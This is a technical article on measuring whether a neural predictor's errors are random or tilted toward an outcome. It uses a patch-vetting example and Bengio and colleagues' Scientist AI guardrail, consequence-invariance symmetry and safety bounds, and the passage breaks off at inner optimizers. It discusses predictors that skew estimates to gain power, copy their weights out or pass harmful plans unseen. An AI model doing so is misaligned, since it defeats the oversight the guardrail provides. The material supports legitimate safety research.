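# Telling random error from outcome-directed distortion in learned probability estimates

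## What a learned probability estimate is and how it can be wrong

A probability estimate is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a statement is to be true, given the available evidence. Weather services and insurers have long computed such numbers with statistical models, and neural networks now produce them too, even for open questions such as whether a piece of code is safe to run. A predictor is a network that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. All predictors make errors because the data and computing power used to train them are limited. Most of these errors are unrelated to what happens after the predictor answers. But people act on probabilities, so an answer can change what happens next, and a predictor's errors might consistently favor one result. Distinguishing errors that favor a result from those unrelated to it is a statistical problem.

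Suppose a software company buys patches, which are small changes to an existing program, from two suppliers, A and B. On average, 20% of the patches contain a fault. Before the company uses a patch, a predictor estimates from the code the chance that the patch is faulty. The company releases the patch if the estimate is below some limit and sends it back otherwise. A low estimate therefore helps the supplier who wrote the patch, whether or not the estimate is right.

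### How a network learns to return probabilities

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one, an engineer feeds in an old patch that the company already knows to be faulty or sound, and computes a penalty, called the loss, by comparing the network's output with the known result. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. The usual loss is the logarithmic loss, or cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. If the network estimates a 0.2 probability that a patch is faulty, the loss is 1.61 if the patch proves faulty and 0.22 if it proves sound.

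During training, the network sees only whether each patch is faulty or sound, never a correct probability. It still ends up near the right probabilities because of a property of the loss. Suppose that 20% of the patches in some group of lookalikes are faulty. Answering 0.2 for all of them gives an average loss of 0.500, the lowest possible, while answering 0.1 gives 0.545 and answering 0.3 gives 0.526. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they really hold. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the idea to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, who gave the logarithmic rule and the Brier score among their examples. The Brier score is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with 1 for faulty and 0 for sound.

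Some penalties that look reasonable fail this condition. If the penalty is the absolute difference between estimate and outcome, answering 0.2 for every patch in the group gives an average penalty of 0.32, while answering 0 gives 0.20. A network trained on that penalty would learn to pass every patch in the group.

### The posterior, and why a network only approximates it

The right estimate for a particular patch depends on the evidence about it. Suppose the company runs an automated checker that raises a warning on 60% of faulty patches and 15% of sound ones. Before the check, the hypotheses "faulty" and "sound" have prior probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80. When a warning appears, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of a warning under that hypothesis, which gives 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 for "faulty" and 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12 for "sound". Dividing each product by their sum, 0.24, gives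 a posterior probability of 0.50 for both, so the warning raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 50%. If no warning appears, the products are 0.08 and 0.68, and the chance of a fault falls to about 10.5%.

Real questions involve far more than two hypotheses. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the general case in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Each theory of how the data came about is weighted by its prior times the probability of the data under it, and the prior favours theories with short descriptions. The answer to a question is the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Nobody can compute this average exactly for interesting questions. In their example, it is easy to say how likely grass is to be wet if it rains, but the probability that it rained, given wet grass, depends on snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other unstated cause, and the number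 of combinations grows exponentially with the number of causes.

The way around this is to do the computation once, during training. *Position* (2025) describes how to build a prior-data fitted network by drawing artificial data sets from the prior and training a network on them to predict held-back answers. An engineer could simulate a million patches, make 20% of them faulty, draw the warnings at the rates above, and train a network to predict from the warning whether a patch is faulty. The loss is lowest when the network answers 0.50 after a warning and 0.105 without one, which are the probabilities Bayes' rule gives. The loss has to suit the question. *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026) notes that squared error teaches a network only the mean of the posterior distribution, though for a yes-or-no question that mean is the probability itself.

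*Universal priors* (2026) compared a trained network with the exact Bayesian calculation, in cases where the exact calculation takes little compute, and found the two very close. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, also found that such networks generally recover the posterior very well. But part of the remaining gap persisted even in larger networks, especially in settings that were rare in the training data, where independently trained networks also disagreed with one another.

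An estimate's error is the estimate minus a reference probability, ideally the exact posterior. The exact posterior for a patch with a warning is 0.50, so if the predictor returns 0.44, its error is −0.06, whether or not the patch later proves faulty. Errors that come from limited data, computation or network size are approximation errors. They can be random, as when two training runs land on opposite sides of the posterior, or systematic, as when every run underestimates the probability of faults in a programming language that the training data barely cover.

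### What accuracy scores leave out

The company seldom has an exact posterior for real patches, so it would usually check the predictor against the outcomes of many patches. The most common check is calibration. A predictor is calibrated if about 20% of the patches to which it gives a 20% chance of being faulty turn out to be faulty, and likewise for every other value it returns. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) define calibration error as the average distance between the estimates and these actual frequencies.

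Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A predictor that assigns 20% to every patch is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between patches. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) makes the same point about a forecaster whose forecasts never vary. A proper scoring rule is stricter because the expected score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the estimates separate good patches from bad. With the checker above, always assigning 20% gives an average Brier score of 0.160, while the exact posterior gives 0.132 (lower is better).

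Neither measure records whom an error helps. Imagine that the posterior is 0.20 for every patch, that A and B send equal numbers, and that the company releases anything with an estimate below 0.18. Three predictors are each off by 0.05 on every patch:

| Predictor | Estimate for A's patches | Estimate for B's patches | Expected Brier score | Calibration error | Patches released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
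| First | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.1625 | 0.05 | all of A's, none of B's |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1625 | 0.05 | none of A's, all of B's |
| Third | 0.15 or 0.25, at random | 0.15 or 0.25, at random | 0.1625 | 0.05 | about half of each |

All three predictors also have the same logarithmic loss and an average error of zero. Yet using the first predictor sends all the business to A, while using the second sends it all to B. Squaring an error or taking its absolute value removes its sign, and averaging the signed errors over both suppliers cancels them out.

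Berta and colleagues point out that a calibration error does not show in which direction a model is wrong, and they split it into overconfidence and underconfidence. An estimate of 0.15 is overconfident here because it overstates the chance that the patch is sound, and 0.25 is underconfident because it understates that chance. This split cannot tell the three predictors apart either, because each errs equally in both ways. To tell them apart, the company has to keep the sign of each error and group the errors by which supplier they help.

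### The Scientist AI and the pattern of its errors

The same gap in the scores matters more when a predictor guards against something worse than a faulty patch. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose the Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. One of its main uses would be as a guardrail on another AI system that takes actions and that its operators do not fully trust. When that system proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is building the Scientist AI, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, says that much of the work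 is still to be done.

The design has a generator, which proposes hypotheses and explanations, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to them. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because the generator's suggestions have no effect until the estimator has evaluated them. A step called contextualization separates established facts in the training data from things people have said. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain source wrote this on a certain date, and the estimator has to infer whether the claim is true. This is meant to keep the network from adopting the goals of the people who wrote the text. Training then moves the estimator toward the posterior on a fixed dataset, with no feedback about the effects of its answers, a property called consequence invariance.

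*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the guardrail a rule for the predictor's own answers. The guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it stays silent, both expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by a set threshold or more, the system withholds it. For example, going from a 1% to a 2% chance of harm raises the log-odds by about 0.70.

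They accept that the predictor will only approximate the posterior, with an error that depends on the computing budget, and that the posterior itself can mislead if the data are poor. For ordinary errors they propose a safety margin, which means using a stricter threshold or giving no answer when the estimate is uncertain. This works as long as the errors are smaller than the margin. But they expect accuracy on most questions, not all, and a predictor with finite training may be badly overconfident on a few, so it matters a good deal which questions those are.

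If a harmful plan needs many separate approvals, random errors would let some steps through and block others, and the plan would probably stall. Errors of the same size that all favored approving the plan's steps would let it run to the end. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues see this second pattern as the danger, and they derive a bound on how likely training is to produce it, under assumptions that they defend mostly with informal arguments. Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) describes the feared case as a predictor whose estimates are skewed in ways that gain it more power or computing resources. Such a predictor could still have an excellent average accuracy score, because the questions that matter may be a tiny share of all questions.

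### Deciding whether a pattern could be chance

Random errors sometimes fall mostly in one direction by chance, so an apparent pattern needs a test. Suppose the company computes the exact posterior, which is slow and expensive, for 20 of A's patches and finds the predictor's estimate was too low for 15 of them.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise description of the case where there is no effect. Here it could be that each error is equally likely to fall above or below the posterior, independently of the others, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If 15 of 20 errors fall on the same side, the p-value is about 0.041, because 20 fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 4.1% of the time. By a common convention, researchers reject the null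 hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the predictor is unbiased, which also depends on how plausible a bias was before the test.

Power is the probability that a test detects a bias of a given size when the bias is present. If the predictor's estimates were too low on 70% of A's patches, a test on 20 patches would find the 15 or more low estimates required for significance only about 42% of the time. In the remaining cases, the company would find nothing significant and would be wrong to conclude that the predictor treats A's patches evenly. Checking more patches raises the power.

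A small p-value also does not identify the cause. Perhaps A writes in a programming language that the training data barely cover. Hülskamp and colleagues found that errors persist in rare settings of this kind. The estimates for A would then tend to be too low even if the company never released a patch based on them.

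## When an error counts as favouring an outcome

Three properties of errors are easy to confuse. An error is systematic if it recurs in the same direction rather than averaging out over many questions or training runs. It correlates with an outcome if it tends to make that outcome likelier. It is an outcome-directed distortion if it arises because it favours the outcome, so it would reverse direction if the opposite answer began to favour that outcome. A predictor whose estimate for every patch is 0.02 too low makes systematic errors, but they do not favour A over B. The rare-language errors are systematic and also correlate with A's success. They would be outcome-directed only if they arose partly because they favour A's success.

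The two kinds of error affect other questions differently. The rare-language errors should not appear where A's language plays no part, and more training data in that language would remove them. A distortion in A's favour could appear in any answer that affects A's business, such as whether A will deliver on time or whether a complaint about A is true. The designers of the Scientist AI worry about this coordinated pattern.

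### Splitting an error into parts

Measuring a lean toward an outcome starts with naming the outcome. Each question then gets a direction label s, which is +1 if a higher answer makes the outcome likelier, −1 if a lower answer does, and 0 if the answer makes no difference. The error e on a question splits into three parts:

e = a + b·s + u

The common error a is the same on every question. The directional bias b is the average shift toward the named outcome, and a negative b is a shift away from it. The remainder u averages zero among questions with the same label.

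Suppose the company needs one patch for each job and gets an offer from each supplier. The named outcome is releasing A's patches instead of B's. A higher estimate makes this outcome less likely if the patch is from A (s = −1) and more likely if it is from B (s = +1). If the mean error is −0.03 on A's patches and −0.01 on B's, then a − b = −0.03 and a + b = −0.01, so a = −0.02 and b = 0.01. The predictor underestimates the probability of a fault by 0.02 overall, and it shifts each estimate by a further 0.01 in A's favour, down for A and up for B. Someone who checked only B's patches would find the estimates too low and might conclude that the predictor favours B.

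Separating a from b requires questions with different labels. If the named outcome is that the company releases more patches of any kind, a lower estimate helps for both suppliers, so every label is −1 and an average error of −0.02 determines only a − b. Asking for the chance that a patch is sound adds a label of +1, because a higher answer makes release more likely. If those answers are on average 0.02 too high, then a = 0 and b = 0.02, so the predictor's errors favour release however the question is worded. If they are 0.02 too low, then a = −0.02 and b = 0, so the predictor gives low estimates for both questions, whichever outcome they favour.

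A statistical test can estimate b from a sample of answers. But b is half the difference between two group averages, which can differ for many reasons.

### Innocent causes of a directional bias

Some predictors give estimates that are too close to 0.5. Suppose each estimate is a tenth of the way from the posterior to 0.5. If the posterior is 0.20 for every patch, every estimate is 0.23 and b is zero. But if A's patches are riskier, with a posterior of 0.30 against 0.10 for B's, the estimates are 0.32 and 0.14. The overestimate is larger for B, and b = 0.01, the same value as in the example above.

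Language models that forecast real events show this error and its opposite. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that pushing forecasts toward 0 or 1 made them significantly more accurate. The best method was Platt scaling, which in its simplest form multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by a constant. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models that were given prediction-market prices still tended to assign lower probabilities than the market to events that later happened. One model, Llama 4 Scout, rarely gave an extreme probability even when the market's probability was close to 0 or 1.

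Hedging is not universal, though. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log-odds of its own forecasts by √3 to undo any hedging, and the Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found overconfidence in all five models it tested on 300 prediction-market questions. Overconfidence pushes estimates away from one half, so in the patch example it would reverse the sign of b.

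The same model can err in both ways. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports overconfidence on questions from the betting site Polymarket and underconfidence on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic statistics. Its correction therefore includes a separate adjustment for each source. If A's patches resembled the Polymarket questions and B's resembled the DBnomics questions, the estimates would be too low for A and too high for B, and b would be positive even if the posteriors were equal.

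Unbalanced data can have a similar effect. A network that has seen few of A's patches may rely on what it learned from B's. If A's true rate is 0.30 and the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward B's rate of 0.10, the estimate becomes 0.28. If B's estimates are correct, b is again 0.01. Relying on B's patches would not favour A if the two suppliers had equal fault rates.

A third cause is class weighting, in which an engineer makes errors on one class count for more in the loss. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) derived its exact effect in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*. If the loss on faulty patches counts double, the answer with the lowest expected loss is 2p/(1 + p) instead of the posterior p. This doubles the odds, p/(1 − p), so a posterior of 0.20 (odds of 1:4) becomes 0.333 (odds of 1:2).

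They checked the formula on 112,120 chest X-rays, of which fewer than 2% showed pneumonia. They trained networks that weighted pneumonia and its absence equally, at 0.9 to 0.1, and at 0.99 to 0.01. Only the equally weighted network was calibrated, and the others' errors were about as large as the formula predicts. At a weight of 0.99, the formula predicts that a 2% chance of pneumonia will be scored as about 67%. Dividing the predicted odds by the ratio of the weights restored calibration.

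Human opinion in the training text is harder to undo. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat, where each further claim makes an ordinary language model more likely to repeat it. If reviewers keep praising A's code, a network that treats the praise as fact will underestimate A's faults. This could happen even if A's patches were as risky as B's.

The table gives the value of b for each cause. The class-weight figures follow from the formula, and the other sizes are illustrative.

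| Cause | b when every posterior is 0.20 | b when it is 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates move a tenth of the way toward one half | 0 | +0.01 |
| Estimates move the same distance away from one half | 0 | −0.01 |
| Few training patches from A, so estimates for A move a tenth of the way toward B's rate | 0 | +0.01 |
| Double weight on faulty patches | 0 | −0.04 |
| Praise for A lowers its estimates by 0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

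All of these causes can produce a non-zero b, but the first four do so here only because the suppliers differ in risk. The result can also depend on the scale used to measure the errors. Doubling the odds adds 0.69 to the log-odds of every estimate, regardless of who wrote the patch, so measuring the errors in log-odds would remove the −0.04.

### Errors that follow the outcome

An outcome-directed distortion differs from all of these in how it responds when the stakes change. Suppose the company temporarily wants faulty patches to train its security staff, and now releases those with the highest estimates into a practice system. The code hasn't changed, so neither has the evidence about faults. The named outcome is still that the company releases A's patches instead of B's, but a high estimate now helps A, so the labels become +1 for A and −1 for B.

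Rare-language errors would stay at −0.03 for A and −0.01 for B. With the new labels they give b = −0.01, so they now hurt A. Errors from an outcome-directed distortion would change, perhaps to −0.01 for A and −0.03 for B, which gives b = 0.01 as before. The new labels therefore change the sign of b under an innocent bias, but under an outcome-directed distortion they change the errors instead. Experiments that change the stakes rely on this difference.

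*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same reasoning to define agents causally, as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks water as well as a purpose-built plug, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. Cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the mouse has had a chance to learn that the cheese is usually on the left instead, it will go left. It will also go left if the cheese is usually on the right but the ice gets so slippery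 that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

A change in behavior is not enough, because a system may react to an altered setup for some reason other than its effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a check in which the decision no longer affects anything downstream. If the mouse's choice doesn't affect where it ends up, moving the cheese should not change the choice. For the patch predictor, the check would involve telling the network about the new release rule and that nobody will act on its answer. If the estimates still shift, the cause may be something in the wording, such as a hint that the patches are unusually risky.

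They also distinguish a finished system from the process that made it. A thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. By their definition, the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its design process. They say the same of most networks trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for the results of its actions. The finished network is usually fixed, but the training process would have produced a different one in a different environment.

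A predictor's errors can depend on an outcome in two ways. The network might read in its context which answer would help A and adjust its estimate. Changing the context would then reveal the distortion. Or the dependence might come from how the predictor was chosen. Suppose a manager with a stake in A picks, out of ten trained networks, the one that releases the most patches from A. The manager chose that network for the outcome its low estimates for A produce, but those estimates would stay the same under a new release rule. Only repeating the selection under the new rule would reveal the dependence, because the manager would then pick another network.

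Two conditions limit what the causal definition can establish. The system must be able to learn of the change, since a mouse that does not know the cheese has moved will still go right. The answer also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model. If the real goal is missing, Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels its nearest included causes as goals instead. For example, a predictor that favoured quick releases could appear to favour A if A's patches were usually the quickest to install.

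### Consequence invariance as a symmetry

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues express neutrality between outcomes as a mathematical symmetry. They start from possible worlds, each of which determines whether every statement about the past and future is true. The prior assigns a probability to every set of worlds that a statement can describe.

A shuffle is a one-to-one rearrangement of these worlds that sends each world to one with the same past and each set of worlds to a set with the same prior probability. For example, if the company will toss a fair coin next week, swapping every world where it lands heads with the matching world where it lands tails is a shuffle. Swapping worlds where it rains tomorrow with worlds where it snows is not a shuffle if the past makes rain more likely than snow.

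A shuffle also translates questions, for example turning "the coin lands heads" into "the coin lands tails". A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answer to a question and its translation under every shuffle. A predictor that returns 0.55 for heads and 0.45 for tails is therefore not consequence-invariant.

The exact posterior always passes. The posterior probability of a statement y in a context x is the prior probability of x, y and the data together, divided by the prior probability of x and the data. A shuffle translates x and y but doesn't change the data, because the data are in the past. The numerator and denominator therefore become the prior probabilities of shuffled sets of worlds. A shuffle preserves prior probabilities by definition, so the ratio stays the same.

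An inaccurate predictor can also be consequence-invariant. One that always returns 0.5 is, and so is any predictor whose answer depends only on the posterior, such as one that moves every estimate a tenth of the way toward one half. A network whose errors are random can fail to be consequence-invariant, for instance by returning 0.52 for heads and 0.49 for tails. Bengio and colleagues expect that a network will almost certainly fail at the start of training, so they place the requirement on training rather than on the network. Replacing a network with its shuffled version must not change the loss, and the shuffle must not change the probabilities of the training updates. A loss that rewarded networks for making heads come up would violate this requirement, because exchanging heads and tails would change which network received the reward.

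The condition places little direct constraint on the estimates for the two suppliers. A and B have different histories, and a shuffle may not alter the past, so no shuffle can simply exchange them. But suppose a coin toss next week decides whether the company releases the patches with the lowest or the highest estimates. Exchanging heads and tails then exchanges the two release rules without changing the code, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give the same probability of a fault whether the context mentions heads or tails.

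Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to illustrate how the condition limits steering. A marker moves along the whole numbers, one step left or right at a time. If the predictor's released estimate of the chance of a step to the right is between 1/4 and 3/4, that estimate becomes the actual chance. For example, if the predictor returns 0.6, the chance is 0.6. The predictor could therefore steer the marker without any accuracy score revealing it, because every estimate in this range is correct.

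The relevant shuffle swaps left and right by flipping the random bits behind every step and replacing each released estimate q with 1 − q. This preserves the prior if the prior treats all possible released estimates as equally likely, as Bengio and colleagues assume. The pull at position z, written pull(z), is the estimate at z minus one half, so a positive pull pushes the marker to the right. Invariance under this swap requires the estimated chance of a step right at z to equal that of a step left at −z. Therefore pull(−z) = −pull(z), so pull is an odd function and is zero at z = 0.

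To steer the marker to +5 from everywhere, a predictor would need to push it right at every position below 5. No consequence-invariant predictor can do this, because if pull(3) is +0.1, then pull(−3) must be −0.1, which pushes the marker away from +5.

An invariant predictor can still steer the marker to zero. Pushing left at 3 and right at −3 with equal strength satisfies the condition, so the condition does not rule out a target at the centre of the symmetry. In a variant of the example, the positions form a ring and a random offset decides after deployment where the marker starts. No position is then special, so an invariant predictor cannot steer toward any of them. More generally, the protection depends on how many shuffles turn the target into a separate alternative that the predictor's questions can describe. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this.

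The condition is presented as a specification "rather than a practical black-box test". To show that a predictor violates it, an investigator has to find a symmetry that moves the relevant events, and real events seldom have an obvious one. Tossing a coin to choose the release rule creates such a symmetry. Even then, a single failure proves little, because a quirk in the training text may make a network respond differently to "heads" and "tails".

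### Whether a weighted classifier has a preference

Fornasiere and colleagues apply the idea of broken symmetry more loosely. They call a system goal-directed if, all else being equal, it prefers one of two previously symmetric outcomes. By their account, a classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic loss is not goal-directed, but one trained with double the weight on one class "does have a preference".

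For a coin toss, this agrees with the formal definition. Doubling the weight on heads raises the estimate for heads from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the estimate for tails to 1/3, although nothing in the prior or the past distinguishes the two. The remark fits patches less well, because "faulty" and "sound" already start at unequal probabilities, 0.20 and 0.80. Once trained, the weighted network returns 0.333 whether that answer helps A, hurts A or changes nothing, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it is more like the rock than the mouse.

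The engineer may still have had an outcome in mind. Caplin and colleagues give two reasons for using class weights: a class is rare, or the weights serve an external objective, such as avoiding missed faults because they cost more than false alarms. An engineer with such an objective would choose different weights if the costs changed, so the bias toward "faulty" exists because of an outcome. An engineer who used weights because a class was rare might choose the same ones and get an identical network, so no test of the finished network alone could tell the two cases apart.

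The remark is therefore too broad as a definition of outcome-directed distortion, because under it a bias toward an answer would count as a preference for the answer's consequences. It is more reasonable as a rule for designers, since Bengio and colleagues require a loss that only the exact posterior minimizes, and a weighted loss fails this requirement whatever the engineer's reasons for using it. When the weights are known, the error is easy to correct. Here, halving the odds turns 0.333 back into 0.20.

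## How likely coordinated errors are to arise by chance

Neutral training can still produce a predictor whose errors happen to favour a harmful outcome, just as a fair coin can land heads ten times in a row. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues argue that this should be very rare if the harm requires many errors in the same direction. Their examples include an AI system copying its weights to an outside server, or slowly concentrating money or computing power in one actor's hands. The argument does not cover harms that a single ordinary mistake could cause.

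Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a network with random weights is very unlikely to have a persistent goal, because pursuing one takes many coordinated choices. But deployed networks have been trained, so the argument also has to cover how training affects those odds.

### Predictors with equal scores

Bengio and colleagues compare predictors with about the same loss, which here measures distance from the posterior. They divide the range of possible losses into intervals of equal width, and a loss band is the set of all predictors whose loss falls in one interval. Predictors in the same band are about equally inaccurate overall, but they can err on different questions and in different directions.

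Suppose ten patches from A and ten from B each have a posterior of 0.20, and every estimate is 0.05 too high or too low. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible patterns of errors, all with the same expected Brier score and therefore in the same band by that score. Every error favours A in exactly one pattern, which has a chance of about one in a million if all patterns are equally likely. But if A needs only at least 15 of the 20 errors in its favour, 21,700 patterns qualify, and the chance is about 2%.

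A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The probability of harm in each case comes from the exact posterior. If the chance of harm is 0.1% when the system always stays silent and 1% when it answers, the log-odds rise by 2.3, so the predictor is dangerous under a limit of 2. This limit applies to the whole deployment, whereas the guardrail's threshold applies to one answer at a time. A stricter limit allows less harm but makes more predictors count as dangerous.

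### The safety bound

The bound multiplies two numbers. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are still random. C_bad limits how much training can raise that fraction: at every step and in every band, the fraction is at most C_bad times its initial value in the same band. For every training step t,

probability that the predictor at step t is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

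Suppose there are two bands. At the start, 1 predictor in a million is dangerous in the first band and 4 in a million are dangerous in the second, and training raises neither fraction more than 50-fold. Then R_shell is 4 in a million, C_bad is 50, and the bound is 200 in a million, or 0.02%. If 30% of training runs are in the first band at some step and 70% are in the second, the actual probability is at most 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 200 = 155 in a million. The general proof uses the same calculation, because the overall probability is an average over the bands and cannot exceed the largest value being averaged.

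Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result that does not need C_bad. As a predictor approaches the posterior, deploying it becomes as safe as deploying the posterior. The bound extends this protection to every earlier stage of training, which matters because real training always stops before the predictor reaches the posterior.

The proof does not show that R_shell is small or that training adds little. These are assumptions, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad directly in practice. A finite C_bad is also not enough to make the bound useful. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is a million, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. With the same R_shell, C_bad would have to be below 10,000 to bring the bound below 1%.

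R_shell is also harder to judge than it looks, because it covers the low-loss bands. Typical random networks are very inaccurate, and their lack of goals tells us little about the extremely rare ones that are as accurate as a trained network. Bengio and colleagues recognise that they need a stronger claim that covers these rare networks, and they support it with a structural argument rather than a proof for any specific harm.

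The result also rests on a separate assumption that even the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. The risk from many answers that each pass the threshold could add up. If fifty answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.09 and the effects add, the total rise of 4.5 takes a 0.1% chance of harm to about 8%. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and limits it to hidden goals in the predictor.

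### Ten thousand judgments and a single cause

Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. The harm they consider is severe damage to the mental health of many initially healthy users, which would take a long period of gradual influence, with the guardrail wrongly passing many of the chatbot's replies to each user. With 100 users and 100 safety-critical replies per user, the guardrail has to make 10,000 errors in the dangerous direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

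Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence, but the illustration does. Suppose instead that 1% of the predictors in the band share one flaw that makes them underestimate the risk of every such reply, and that the rest make none of these errors. Each error still occurs in 1% of predictors, but the fraction that make all 10,000 is now also 1%, or 10^−2.

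Between these extremes, the result depends on the number of separate causes. If each user's 100 replies share a cause and the users are independent, the fraction is 0.01^100 = 10^−200. If five independent flaws account for all the errors, it is 10^−10. The formal argument allows for this because it uses the effective number of independent errors that the harm requires, not the number of judgments. But nobody has measured that number for a real network, where the same weights produce every answer. A network that had learned to treat a warm tone as a sign of safety could make the same mistake in thousands of conversations.

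The guardrail's rule, which compares the chance of harm if the answer is released with the chance if it is withheld, is vulnerable to such a flaw. A network that never learned to distinguish the two cases would return the same estimate for both, so every answer would pass. This could happen without any part of the network being biased toward harm. Because a low estimate of added risk always helps the harmful plan, a common error does the same damage as a directional bias.

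### The geometric version of the argument

An appendix to the paper uses a geometric argument instead of assuming independence. A predictor's errors on 10,000 questions can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 10,000 dimensions, one for each question. The arrow's length is the total error, and its direction is how that error is divided among the questions. In the simplest case, which Bengio and colleagues call isotropic, all arrows in a band have the same length and every direction is equally likely.

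Let d be the number of dimensions and m the number that matter for the harm. The harm-relevant share of an arrow is the part of its squared length that lies in those m dimensions, and its average is r = m/d. Suppose that a dangerous predictor needs a share of at least v, where v is larger than r. The lemma says that the fraction of predictors reaching this share is at most

exp(−(d/2) · D), where D = v ln(v/r) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − r))

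With 100 harm-relevant dimensions out of 10,000, the average share is 1%. If danger requires a share of 5%, then D = 0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.0413. Multiplying by d/2 = 5,000 gives about 206, so the bound is about e^−206, or 2 × 10^−90. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

| All dimensions (d) | Harm-relevant dimensions (m) | Average share | Required share (v) | Upper bound on the dangerous fraction |
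|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 5% | e^−206 (about 10^−90) |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 2% | e^−19.6 (about 3 × 10^−9) |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1.2% | e^−0.95 (about 0.39) |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% | e^−20.3 (about 2 × 10^−9) |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 5% | e^−131,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.05% | e^−202 (about 10^−88) |

Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous predictors to be rare mainly because d is enormous, roughly the number of questions anyone could ask. The table supports this only if the required share stays fixed as d grows. If danger instead always requires five times the average share, a hundredfold increase in d leaves the exponent almost unchanged, at about twice m. Rarity then depends on how many independent errors the harm requires, as in the chatbot example.

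The full bound adds three corrections to the exponent: one for the number of different harmful patterns, one for any tilt in the random starting weights, and one for the enrichment that training adds. The tilt could lower the bound, because a network that starts with estimates near 0.5 is far from confidently calling a harmful action safe. Bengio and colleagues expect the other two corrections to be on the order of m, but the argument depends on the constants, which nobody has estimated. In the first row, if both corrections are 100 and the tilt is zero, the exponent goes from −206 to about −6, and the bound rises from 10^−90 to 0.16%. If both are 110, the exponent is positive and the bound is useless.

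Bengio and colleagues also warn that the exponent can collapse if harmful errors lie along flat directions of the loss, where errors can grow while the loss hardly rises. Predictors in the same band can then have much larger errors in those directions. In the first row, suppose that a squared error in the 100 harm-relevant dimensions raises the loss only a tenth as much as an equal error elsewhere. The typical harm-relevant share then rises from 1% to about 9%, and more than 99% of the predictors in the band would reach the required 5%.

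Flat directions are plausible because questions that rarely appear in training contribute little to the average loss. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that a minimum proportion of the training questions concern harm. This helps, but an overall minimum does not guarantee much weight for any one kind of harm question, and a harmful plan could depend on the kinds that training covers least.

### Whether training would remove an inner optimizer

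One possible shared cause is a goal inside the network. Training searches for weights that give a low loss, and the network it finds may itself run a search, choosing answers by the effects they would have. AI safety researchers call such a network, or the part of it that searches, an inner optimizer. It would make errors wherever they served its goal, and always in the direction that served it, so a single goal would produce ten thousand coordinated errors without coincidence.

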